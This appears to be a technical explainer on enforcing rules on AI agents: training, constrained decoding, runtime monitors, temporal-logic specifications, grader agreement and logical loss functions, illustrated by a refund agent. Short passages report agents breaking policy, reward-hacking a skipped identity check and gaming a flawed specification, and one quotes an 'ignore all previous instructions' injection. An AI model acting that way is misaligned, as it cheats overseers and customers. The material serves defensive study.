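# Enforcing behavioural rules on AI models: training them in or checking afterwards

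## Behavioural rules and the points where they can be enforced

A behavioural rule states what an AI model must or must not output or do, worded so that each output or sequence of actions either meets it or breaks it. Businesses need such rules wherever the law or a company policy prescribes how to handle a request. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks, covers banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, all fields where regulators prescribe the procedure. To enforce a rule, a developer can train the model until it complies, or leave the model unchanged and check its outputs before they take effect. Several methods fall between these two.

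### A refund agent and its three rules

The running example is a refund agent for an online shop. An agent, in this sense, is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that read or change records in other systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. The same guide counts large refunds among the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight until the developer has more confidence in the agent. The shop's agent can look up an order, check a customer's identity, issue a refund and hand a case to a member of staff. It has three rules:

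- R1: every case gets exactly one decision: approve, decline or refer.
- R2: an identity check must come before any refund over $500.
- R3: a refusal must not pass judgement on the customer.

R1 concerns form, and a program can test it by counting the decisions in the case file. R2 concerns procedure. A refund call looks the same whether or not an identity check came before it, so the test needs a record of the earlier steps. R3 concerns meaning. It allows "The return period ended on 3 March" but not "You should have read the terms", and no list of banned words would separate the two. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a standard test of customer-service agents, has a rule of each kind: the agent may make at most one tool call at a time, must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and must not give subjective comments.

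A correct final result does not show that the agent followed the rules. An agent can send the right amount to the right account without doing the required identity check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered a customer a cancellation and a $100 travel certificate against policy. The agent still got full marks on the benchmark, because the conversation ended before the offer changed anything in the database.

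The easiest way to give a model a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, but nothing there enforces it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of that year, attempted a refund to a forbidden payment account even though the policy was in its prompt.

### How a model produces a reply

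A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. After "so long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes as

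$$p_\theta(s_{1:T}\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{0:t-1})$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt, $s_1$ to $s_T$ are the tokens of the reply, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the right decision in a training case is "refer", the loss is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

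In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete reply, and a program or a second model scores it with a single number, the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable, without needing any correct text to copy.

Both kinds of training change the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The softmax, the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Training can therefore make a forbidden token extremely rare, but it cannot make that token impossible under plain sampling.

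### One request, five points of enforcement

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of $620 on a tablet. The developer's first chance to influence what happens comes long before the request, while the model is still learning from examples. A constraint loss is a differentiable penalty for breaking a logical rule, added to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$$

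The number $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts relative to everything else. For R1, the penalty could grow whenever the model gives high probability to both "approve" and "decline" in the same case. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025), a survey of methods that join neural networks with explicit rules, describes two ways to enforce a rule on a network. One is to add a term like this penalty, and the other is to tailor the network itself.

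Later in training, the developer can use a rule-based reward. The model works through many simulated refund cases, and a program checks each finished attempt and lowers its score if the model issued a refund over $500 without first checking identity. A grading model can do the scoring where a program cannot. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a customer-support agent using a judge model that compares sampled answers with a rulebook. The judge's score is multiplied by the rest of the reward, so a factually correct answer can still lose reward if it breaks a rule, for instance by telling an invited friend what bonus the inviter receives.

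Constrained decoding enforces a rule while the model writes its reply to the customer's request. At each step, it blocks every token that would make the output invalid, so in the decision field the model can write only "approve", "decline" or "refer", whatever probabilities it assigns to other tokens. Output correction is applied afterwards and changes the finished prediction to satisfy the rule, for example by keeping only the more probable of two conflicting decisions.

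Next, the model outputs a call to the refund function for $620. A runtime guard, a component outside the model, can inspect the call before it executes and block it, change it or pass it to a person. The natural choice for R2 is a symbolic monitor, which checks recorded events against explicit rules and gives a definite verdict. Here it finds no identity check in the record and stops the refund. R3 needs a classifier guard, a trained model that reads the draft refusal and estimates the probability that the draft breaks the rule.

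The position of a guard determines which violations it can catch. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's documentation for its agent software, states that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. It advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that causes the side effect. A check placed there still doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer. In a trace from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent told a customer that $989.70 would go back to a Mastercard, although the customer had paid with a gift card and the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. A guard on the refund function would have stopped the payment, but only after the agent had promised it to the customer.

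The last point is the later review of logs, which cannot recover the $620 but can settle questions that have no answer earlier. For example, a case with no decision breaks R1 only once the case has closed, because a decision might still come until then. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system for testing agents against written procedures, makes the same distinction. It blocks a call when the record so far already proves a violation, but waits until the run is over to check any requirement that something must eventually happen.

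### Why "training or checking" is not a clean pair

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws the usual contrast between deterministic enforcement at runtime and statistical shaping of the weights. A constraint loss and a symbolic monitor fit this contrast well, but constrained decoding does not. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not training, and it prevents invalid output from being generated instead of checking finished output.

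Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, shows how gradual the boundary is. While the model writes a tool call, a logic solver tests whether that call, added to the record of earlier calls, would break a rule such as "authenticate before access". If it would, the system backs up and has the model generate something else. When a model's owner does not expose the full token probabilities, Agent-C resamples whole calls instead, which is hard to distinguish from a guard that blocks a call and asks for another attempt.

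One written rule can also serve at several points. Elkoussy and Perez use a single specification, the machine-testable form of a rule, to score finished logs, block tool calls and supply a training reward. This keeps the rule used in training from drifting away from the rule used to block tool calls. However, a mistake in the specification carries into all three uses, and they leave open how such mistakes affect scores and training. Describing a method by when it acts and what it changes is therefore more informative than classifying it as training or checking.

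### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules violations out, while a soft constraint only penalises them or makes them less likely. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing agents at runtime, adds escalation constraints, which transfer control to a person when some condition holds. It also gives a small worked argument that a penalty cannot in general replace a hard constraint.

Applied to the refund agent, it runs as follows. The agent can carry out the identity check, for a reward of 0, or it can rely on the customer's word that an earlier check took place. The shortcut saves time and usually earns a reward $G$. With probability $\epsilon$ no check ever took place, the refund breaks R2, and the developer subtracts a penalty $M$. The shortcut has the higher expected reward whenever

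$$(1-\epsilon)G-\epsilon M>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \epsilon<\frac{G}{G+M}$$

With $G=1$ and $M=99$, the threshold is 1%. If fewer than one customer in a hundred is wrong or lying, training that maximises reward will favour the shortcut. Raising $M$ to 999 lowers the threshold to one in a thousand, but training will still favour the shortcut below it.

The argument is limited, because a developer who knows $\epsilon$ can pick a large enough $M$. But for rare violations $\epsilon$ is usually a guess, and Besanson notes that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically unstable. The alternative is to forbid any behaviour with a non-zero chance of violation, however much reward it would earn.

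Constraint losses and rule-based rewards are soft, while constrained decoding and guards that block are hard. A method that acts at runtime is not necessarily hard, however. In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez test, the guard blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it.

### Three yardsticks and two costs

Reliability covers both the violation rate and whether that rate is guaranteed or only observed. The violation rate is the share of outputs or runs, on a stated set of inputs, that break the rule. Two violations in 1,000 test cases is an observed rate for those cases. Because sampling is random, the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next, so *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, follows the practice of measuring agents over repeated runs. A blocking guard can offer a guarantee only if every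 route to a payment passes through it and the specification captures what the shop meant by the rule.

Generalisation is whether compliance holds on new inputs, with new tools and under deliberate attack. If the shop adds a function that issues store credit, a model trained only on card refunds might not run the identity check before using it, and a monitor that covers only the card-refund function will miss store credit entirely. OpenAI gives an example of an attack in which a message tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account.

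Auditability is how much an outsider can confirm without taking the developer's word. Nobody can point to where R2 is stored in a model's weights. With a symbolic monitor, the rules and the log are both written documents. Besanson shows that an auditor who has them can mechanically check each recorded action against each rule without access to the model, in time proportional to the length of the log multiplied by the number of rules. This check confirms that the system followed its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, describes a general trade-off in which symbolic components are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

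The time needed to enforce a rule varies more between rules than between methods. Besanson estimates that a simple check on recorded data takes from microseconds to a few milliseconds, while a call to a strong language model takes tens of seconds. R2 therefore takes almost no time to check. R3 is slow to check if the guard is a second large model, since that can double the delay at each step. Besanson advises against such guards and recommends a small classifier or a fixed rule instead. Some software hides the delay by running the check alongside the agent. OpenAI recommends this where speed matters most, and a blocking check where starting the agent before the check finishes would carry too much cost or risk.

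A rule is easier to change in a monitor than in a trained model. If the shop lowers the limit in R2 from $500 to $300, the monitor needs only one new number, while the model needs new examples, another training run and new tests.

### The opening case for each side

Training shapes every output, including the sentences that no guard inspects, and it adds no delay at runtime. It can also teach a model to complete a task within the rules, which a guard cannot do by itself. If a guard blocks a refund because the agent skipped the identity check, the customer is still waiting. A model trained to run the check first can complete the case. Training can also reduce the number of forbidden actions an agent proposes, which waste model calls and reviewers' time. Another benefit is shorter prompts. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)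 reports that real company policy prompts run to about 50,000 tokens, and that training the policy into the weights cut prompt length by as much as 97.3% on a synthetic benchmark. It also found that ordinary training on worked examples needs a great deal of data and works poorly on deeply nested conditions.

One advantage of checking is that a lawyer or an auditor can read the few lines that express R2, and the shop can change them the same day. The check also works on a model that the shop cannot retrain, such as one rented from an outside supplier, and it stays in place when the shop replaces the model. Checking is harder when the violation is found halfway through a transaction. Stopping there can leave records in an inconsistent state, as Elkoussy and Perez warn, so someone has to decide in advance whether the guard should block, warn, undo the earlier steps or call a person.

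## Writing a rule that a machine can test

A program has to judge whether a rule was broken before a guard can respond or training can compute a loss or reward. The developer therefore has to turn each rule into a specification, which is much easier for some of the refund agent's rules than for others.

### From sentences to formulas

R1 is the easiest, because it concerns only the finished case file. Let $a$, $d$ and $r$ stand for "the file contains the decision approve", "decline" and "refer". Propositional logic joins such true-or-false statements with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$), and R1 becomes

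$$(a\lor d\lor r)\land\neg(a\land d)\land\neg(a\land r)\land\neg(d\land r)$$

The first bracket requires at least one decision, and the others forbid any two together. Of the eight combinations of true and false, three pass. The formula differs slightly from the English rule. If the agent records "approve" twice, $a$ is true and the file passes, whereas a program that counts decisions would find two. If a double approval could trigger two payments, the shop needs the program that counts.

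R2 is about order, which propositional logic cannot express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. It treats a run as a sequence of steps $\sigma=s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ and evaluates formulas at positions in that sequence. R2 needs only two of its operators. "Always", written $\square\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds at this step and every later one. "Until", written $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$, means that $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, give the formal definition:

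$$\sigma,i\models\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi\iff\exists k\ge i:\ \sigma,k\models\psi\ \text{ and }\ \sigma,j\models\varphi\ \text{ for all } i\le j<k$$

Let $b$ mean "the agent issues a large refund" (one above the limit in R2) and $c$ mean "an identity check succeeds". Then R2 is

$$(\neg b\ \mathcal{U}\ c)\ \lor\ \square\neg b$$

The formula means that either no large refund happens until a check has succeeded, or no large refund happens at all. The second half, $\square\neg b$, is needed because "until" on its own requires the check to take place eventually. Without the second half, giving a customer a small refund with no check would violate the rule.

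R3 cannot be usefully written as a formula. A developer could define a proposition "this refusal judges the customer" and require it always to be false, but the hard part would be deciding when the proposition is true. The practical alternative is a written criterion, often called a rubric, that a grading model applies to each draft. For R3, the criterion might be whether the message states or implies anything about the customer's honesty, care or intelligence, with a few examples of refusals that do and refusals that do not.

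### Which rules a monitor can enforce during a run

A monitor can block a violation in time only if the steps so far, together with the proposed one, are enough to show that the rule would be broken. A partial run that breaks the rule however it continues is called a bad prefix. For R2, any record that ends in a refund over $500 with no earlier successful check is a bad prefix, and a later check does not change that. The rule "Every complaint is eventually answered" has no bad prefix while the run is still going, because the answer could always come in the next step.

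A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce no other kind of rule. This follows from three limits on such a monitor. It judges each run without comparing it with others. It can't observe what the program will do next, so any partial run it allows must already be acceptable, because the program might stop there. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

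The monitor for R2 has two states, "unchecked" and "checked", and starts each case in "unchecked". In that state it allows everything except a large refund. A successful check moves it to "checked", where it allows everything.

The theorem also excludes some rules that a shop might want. One run cannot show whether a refusal depended on the customer's nationality, because that depends on what the agent would have done for a customer of another nationality. The rule "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" does have a bad prefix, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop the clock. Schneider points out that a limit in execution steps is enforceable, since the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. If the shop set its deadline in steps, halting the agent would satisfy the rule but leave the complaint permanently unanswered.

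R1 combines two requirements. "At most one decision" has a bad prefix, which ends at the second decision, but "at least one" has none. A developer can work around this by rewriting the second requirement as "the agent must not close a case before recording a decision", which has the same form as R2. The monitor can then refuse a call that closes a case with no recorded decision, though it still cannot make the agent decide.

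In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can halt a program and also suppress its actions, insert new ones, or do both. A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions is an edit automaton. Everything that gets through the monitor must obey the rule (soundness), and runs that were already legal must keep their meaning (transparency).

How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads the second standard. If the monitor must let each legal action through before considering the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, editing adds nothing and the monitor can enforce only safety properties. If the monitor may hold actions back, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It queues actions until the run so far is legal, then releases them. In the market example, when a customer tries to take apples, the monitor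 holds back that action until the matching payment arrives.

This only partly works for a refund agent. A monitor can hold an outgoing email, but it can't hold an order lookup, because the agent needs the result before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues say that the strict reading usually suits interactive programs. The monitor is also limited in which actions it can insert. It could add an identity check before a large refund if the check is a database query, but not if it depends on a code that only the customer has.

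Their report also shows that a monitor can enforce more rules if something else has already made certain runs impossible. Combining a monitor with training does not have this effect, because training only makes those runs unlikely.

### Rules that are satisfied and still wrong

An agent that never issues a refund obeys R2 perfectly, which logicians call satisfying the rule vacuously. An agent that refers every case to staff satisfies R1 in the same way. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor that lets nothing through can enforce any property, and the transparency standard is meant to exclude such a monitor. The developer should therefore count how often the rule's condition arose. "No violations in 1,000 cases" means little if only four of them involved a refund over $500. The shop also needs to measure how many legitimate refunds the agent completes.

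A specification can also have gaps. *PolicyBank* (2026) defines a gap as any situation in which the policy as specified and the policy as required differ on an action. R2 has at least one gap, because two refunds of $310 on the same order pass without a check, although the shop presumably meant the rule to apply to the total. There is another gap if the person checked is not the person receiving the money.

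Gaps in a monitor are much easier to notice when they block legitimate actions than when they let prohibited ones through. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a database query language in which any fact that is neither recorded nor derivable counts as false. If the shop renames its identity-check function and forgets to update the monitor, the monitor finds no check and blocks every large refund. Staff will hear about that within the hour, but nobody complains when the monitor misses a new payment route such as store credit. For actions that no rule covers, Palumbo and colleagues make the developer choose a default, allow or deny.

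Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop adds a rule that recalled products must be refunded at once, and the $620 tablet is then recalled. The new rule entitles an unchecked customer to a refund, but the existing rule forbids it. Palumbo and colleagues settle such conflicts by letting any denial override any permission. Here, that protects the shop's money but breaks the recall rule, so the shop should decide in advance whether to accept that result.

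### Errors in translating policy into logic

Companies write their policies in prose, and developers increasingly ask language models to turn them into formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the models' accuracy ranged from 63% (GPT-5 mini) to 83% (GPT-5.2).

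Accuracy varied widely between requirements. The models got a simple "until" rule, the closest relative of R2, right 97% of the time. They got a short rule that allowed a manual override except under two conditions right 17% of the time. They tended to write "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed". The rule was meant to forbid overrides while either condition holds, but this formula doesn't, because an if-then formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. A shop would have the same problem with "refunds are allowed except during a fraud review" unless its specification explicitly ruled out refunds during a review.

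Software that checks only a formula's syntax would have caught almost none of these errors. Newcomb and Ochoa counted two syntax errors, 32 cases of missing logic, and 23 cases in which the formula could be true even though the requirement was broken.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) found lower scores in a larger test, reported in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They built 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas and used a program to check whether each translation was logically equivalent to the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 69% with worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-5.5 reached 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. The formulas were randomly generated and some were far more complex than any refund policy, so accuracy would probably be higher for a rule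 like R2. Newer models may also do better.

A formula can have the right logical structure and still refer to the wrong events. VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, tests translating a sentence's logic separately from matching its phrases to events. On sentences with placeholders, such as "prop_1 until prop_2", the best system translated 100% correctly. When it also had to find the phrases and match them to events in a described world, for instance by linking "long chair" to the object "bench", its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. Bayat and colleagues saw a similar drop, to 48%, when they replaced placeholders with concrete robot tasks. For the shop, the rule's writer has to decide which log entry counts as "an identity check". Elkoussy and Perez avoid this step by writing rules directly over the tool calls that their software records.

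A system can translate a rule into linear temporal logic (LTL) much more accurately if it can ask the rule's author to resolve ambiguities. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports 86% accuracy with this kind of interaction and 44% without it.

A decision may still depend on a language model even when the rules are written in logic. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a logic program makes the final ruling, but a model estimates the facts of each case. Some of the translated policies also have known gaps.

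### How far to trust a grading model

R3 avoids translation into logic, but its verdicts come from a model that can be wrong. Researchers usually measure such a grader by its agreement with people. Raw agreement flatters it when violations are rare, so many also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each flag 10% of refusals at random, they agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

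Agreement between graders depends heavily on the criterion. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, had two grading models judge the same answers. They agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 decisions, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of a sample of 1,000. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the grader matched legal experts on 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589.

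The high figure from SciIntBench measures agreement between models, which is weak evidence that they are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five grading models with three people. On a verifiable rubric, the correlation between models and people reached 88% of the correlation among the people. On two subjective rubrics, it reached only 58% and 66%. R3 is closer to the subjective rubrics.

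People also disagree about such rules, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among human raters as the practical ceiling for a grader. It found that its grader agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with one another. However, it compared the grader with the raters' consensus, but compared the raters with each other in pairs. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the same mismatch made that paper's graders appear to exceed the human level on one rubric, and the advantage vanished when graders and humans were compared in the same way.

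*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting the rubric until the graders agree, which requires no human labels, made graders more consistent with each other but did not bring them closer to human judgments. Earlier work it reviews suggests that representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tend to help, and that complicated rubrics hurt. For R3, the shop would do better to have several staff members label a few hundred real refusals and test each version of the criterion against those labels.

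### Finding and repairing a wrong specification

Two checks are easy enough to run on any formula. Bayat and colleagues use fixed templates to translate the formula back into English, and ask the user to confirm the translation before the system acts on it. VLTL-Bench pairs every formula with one short run that should pass and one that should fail. For R2, a developer could write a dozen such runs by hand, including a small refund with no check, a large refund after a failed check, and two refunds that together exceed the limit.

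If the specification counts a check as done once the agent has requested it, whatever the result, a monitor will allow refunds to people who failed the check. In training, an agent that requests the check and ignores the result will still get full reward.

With the monitor, the evidence of the mistake is in the log, which records a failed check next to a payment. Once someone notices, the developer corrects one condition and runs the new rule over the old records to list every affected case. The mistake is harder to find in the trained model. If the developer scores its test runs with the same faulty specification, they all pass, so a person has to read the runs or compare them with independently labelled examples to find the mistake. Fixing it also requires another training run.

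People also notice an overly strict rule sooner when a monitor enforces it than when a model is trained on it. If a monitor blocks legitimate refunds, customers complain, and the monitor's log shows which rule blocked them. A model trained on the same rule may offer fewer refunds, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

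## Adding a logical rule to the training loss

Once a rule is written as a formula, the developer can add it to training as a constraint loss, the penalty $L_{\text{rule}}$ in $L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$. This penalty needs to fall smoothly as the outputs get closer to compliance, so the pass-or-fail test that a monitor uses won't work. Training computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A test that returns only 0 or 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move the weights.

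The weight $\lambda$ also needs care. If it is too small, the rule has no effect. If it is too large, the model can lower the total by neglecting the task, for instance by referring every case to staff, which satisfies R1. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, recompute the weight during training from the sizes of the two gradients:

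$$\lambda=\alpha\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{rule}}\rVert}$$

With their choice of $\alpha=0.5$, the rule always contributes half as much to each step as the task does. They also apply the penalty at the worst input a search can find near each training example, so that the rule holds around the example as well as at it. For an image, "near" means no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A customer's message has no equivalent measure of nearness, since changing one word can reverse its meaning.

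### Semantic loss

Take a small classifier that reads a refund case and gives a separate probability for each decision: approve 0.7, decline 0.4 and refer 0.1. The three outputs are independent of each other, so they need not add up to 1. Now suppose a program draws each label at random with its own probability. R1 holds if exactly one label comes out true, which can happen in three ways:

$$0.7\cdot0.6\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.4\cdot0.9+0.3\cdot0.6\cdot0.1=0.378+0.108+0.018=0.504$$

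The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\ln 0.504=0.685$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, named it semantic loss. For a formula $\alpha$ and output probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is, up to a constant factor,

$$L^{s}(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\models\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

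The sum runs over every combination $x$ of true and false that satisfies the formula.

If the classifier becomes more confident, with outputs of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of exactly one label rises to 0.888 and the loss falls to 0.119. The loss is the same whichever label has the 0.95, so a classifier that confidently approves a refund it should have declined gets the same penalty as one that is confidently right, because R1 concerns only the number of decisions.

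When the classifier gives "approve" 0.7 and the other two labels 0.4 and 0.1, a training step on the semantic loss alone raises "approve" and lowers the other two, so it strengthens whichever label is already well ahead. If the correct decision was "decline", only the task loss can move the classifier towards it.

Xu and colleagues derived the formula for semantic loss from a list of requirements. One is that making a rule stricter must never lower the loss, which implies that two rules with the same meaning get the same loss, however they are written. Another is that a rule that fixes a single output must give the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They proved that semantic loss is the only function that meets all the requirements, apart from a constant factor.

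In their experiments, the penalty helped when few training images had labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they gave a network labels for only 100 training images and applied the exactly-one rule to the rest. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the rule pushed the network towards a single answer on images with no label. When every image had a label, the penalty made almost no difference (99.3% without it, 99.4% with it), because the network had fitted the labelled data almost perfectly and those labels already obeyed the rule.

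R1 is therefore a poor reason to use semantic loss if the shop has plenty of labelled cases. A softmax over the three decisions would also enforce R1 without semantic loss, since it treats them as alternatives.

The penalty matters more when the rule ties many outputs together. In another experiment, the network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a small grid. Semantic loss raised the share of answers that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. In a third, the network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. The accuracy of individual outputs fell by about three percentage points in both tasks. Even with the penalty, nearly a third of the paths and almost half of the rankings broke the rule, as expected of a soft constraint.

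More recent evidence fits this pattern. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used language models to write the formulas and then trained classifiers with semantic loss. Where a formula matched the true rule exactly, the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by between 0 and 0.02. Most of the gain came from the most constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. One generated formula was so strict that it allowed only 2% of the combinations that the true rule allowed, which excluded most of the labels in the training data. The two terms of the loss then work against each other, and the developer may see only that training goes badly.

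### Replacing "and" and "or" with arithmetic

Fuzzy logics, which are older and cheaper to compute, treat each output as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replace every logical connective with an arithmetic operation. Suppose a classifier for traffic lights gives "red" 0.8 and "green" 0.7, and the rule is "not both red and green". The penalty is the degree to which "red and green" is true, which depends on the version of "and":

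| Fuzzy logic | "$x$ and $y$" | Penalty at 0.8 and 0.7 | Slope for red, green | Penalty at 0.4 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $xy$ | 0.56 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ | 0.50 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | $\min(x,y)$ | 0.70 | 0, 1 | 0.30 |

The slopes matter more for training than the penalties do. The Gödel version takes the smaller of the two values, so training lowers only "green" until the two are equal. The Łukasiewicz version treats both equally, but its penalty and slope are zero whenever the outputs add up to less than 1.

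The product version always gives both outputs some signal here, but it has trouble with rules that require several things to be true together. If two outputs that should both be true are at 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and its slope with respect to each is only 0.01, so training gets the weakest signal where the violation is worst. Taking the logarithm of the product, as semantic loss does with its probability, fixes this by raising the slope to $1/0.01=100$.

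The product's weakness may matter little in practice. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to recognise digits when the only label for each pair of images was the sum of the two digits. The product version reached 91.7% accuracy, Łukasiewicz 87.5% and Gödel 82.9%. Takemura and Inoue suggest that with short rules and plenty of labels, the outputs rarely get close enough to zero for the product's gradient to vanish.

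Fuzzy logics have a more basic defect, which is that the penalty depends on how the developer writes the rule. For the refund classifier's outputs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, R1 has a product truth value of 0.539 when written as "at least one decision, and no two together", but 0.455 when written as "only approve, or only decline, or only refer". The true probability that the rule holds is 0.504. Xu and colleagues found a more severe case when they tried two reasonable fuzzy encodings of the exactly-one rule on MNIST. One always gave the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so the network could learn nothing from either.

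### Connectives designed for training

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) proposed a logic designed from the start for training. Its rules are built from comparisons between numbers, and the penalty for a rule is zero exactly when the rule holds. The comparison $s\le t$ has the penalty $\max(s-t,0)$. "And" adds the penalties of its parts, and "or" multiplies them, so an "or" rule has zero penalty if any one part holds.

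Suppose the shop wants "refer" to score at least as high as the other two decisions while a fraud review is open. The classifier's raw scores are 2.0 for "refer", 2.5 for "approve" and 1.2 for "decline". "Approve" scores 0.5 above "refer" and "decline" scores below it, so the DL2 penalty is $0.5+0=0.5$. Training lowers "approve" and raises "refer" until they are level. The penalty and its gradient are then zero, so the penalty stops changing the scores and leaves no margin between "refer" and "approve". A slightly different case could change the decision back to "approve".

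Flinkow and colleagues point out that the vanishing gradient also hampers the search for violations near a training example, because the search follows the same gradient. They designed Quantitative Linear Logic to keep a signal after the rule is satisfied. In this logic a value can be any number, and lower means truer. The comparison in the example has the value $2.5-2.0=0.5$ for "approve" and $1.2-2.0=-0.8$ for "decline", where anything up to zero counts as satisfied. "Not" changes the sign, and "if $a$ then $b$" is $b-a$. "And" and "or" are smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum:

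$$a\wedge_p b=\frac1p\log\left(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\right),\qquad a\vee_p b=-\frac1p\log\left(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\right)$$

The number $p$ sets how closely they follow the exact maximum and minimum. At $p=1$ the rule in the example has the value 0.74, and the violated comparison gets 79% of the gradient while the satisfied one gets 21%. At $p=5$ the value is almost exactly 0.5, and the violated comparison gets more than 99%. If the score for "approve" falls to 1.9, the rule holds and DL2 gives no further signal, but Quantitative Linear Logic at $p=5$ has the value $-0.09$ and a gradient that keeps widening the gap.

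The designers had to give something up. A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas from 2020, which Flinkow and colleagues take as their starting point, states that no connective on the real numbers can have all three of these properties:

- It is idempotent, so "A and A" has the same value as "A".
- It is associative, so the grouping in "A and B and C" makes no difference.
- It is shadow-lifting, meaning that it is differentiable and strictly increasing in each part, so that an improvement in any part always counts.

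A short argument shows why. Let $f(x,y)$ be such a connective. Then

$$f(x,f(x,y))=f(f(x,x),y)=f(x,y)$$

The first step uses associativity and the second uses idempotence. Since $f$ is strictly increasing in its second argument, equal results with the same first argument require equal second arguments, so $f(x,y)=y$. But then $f$ does not depend on $x$, which contradicts the assumption that it increases with $x$.

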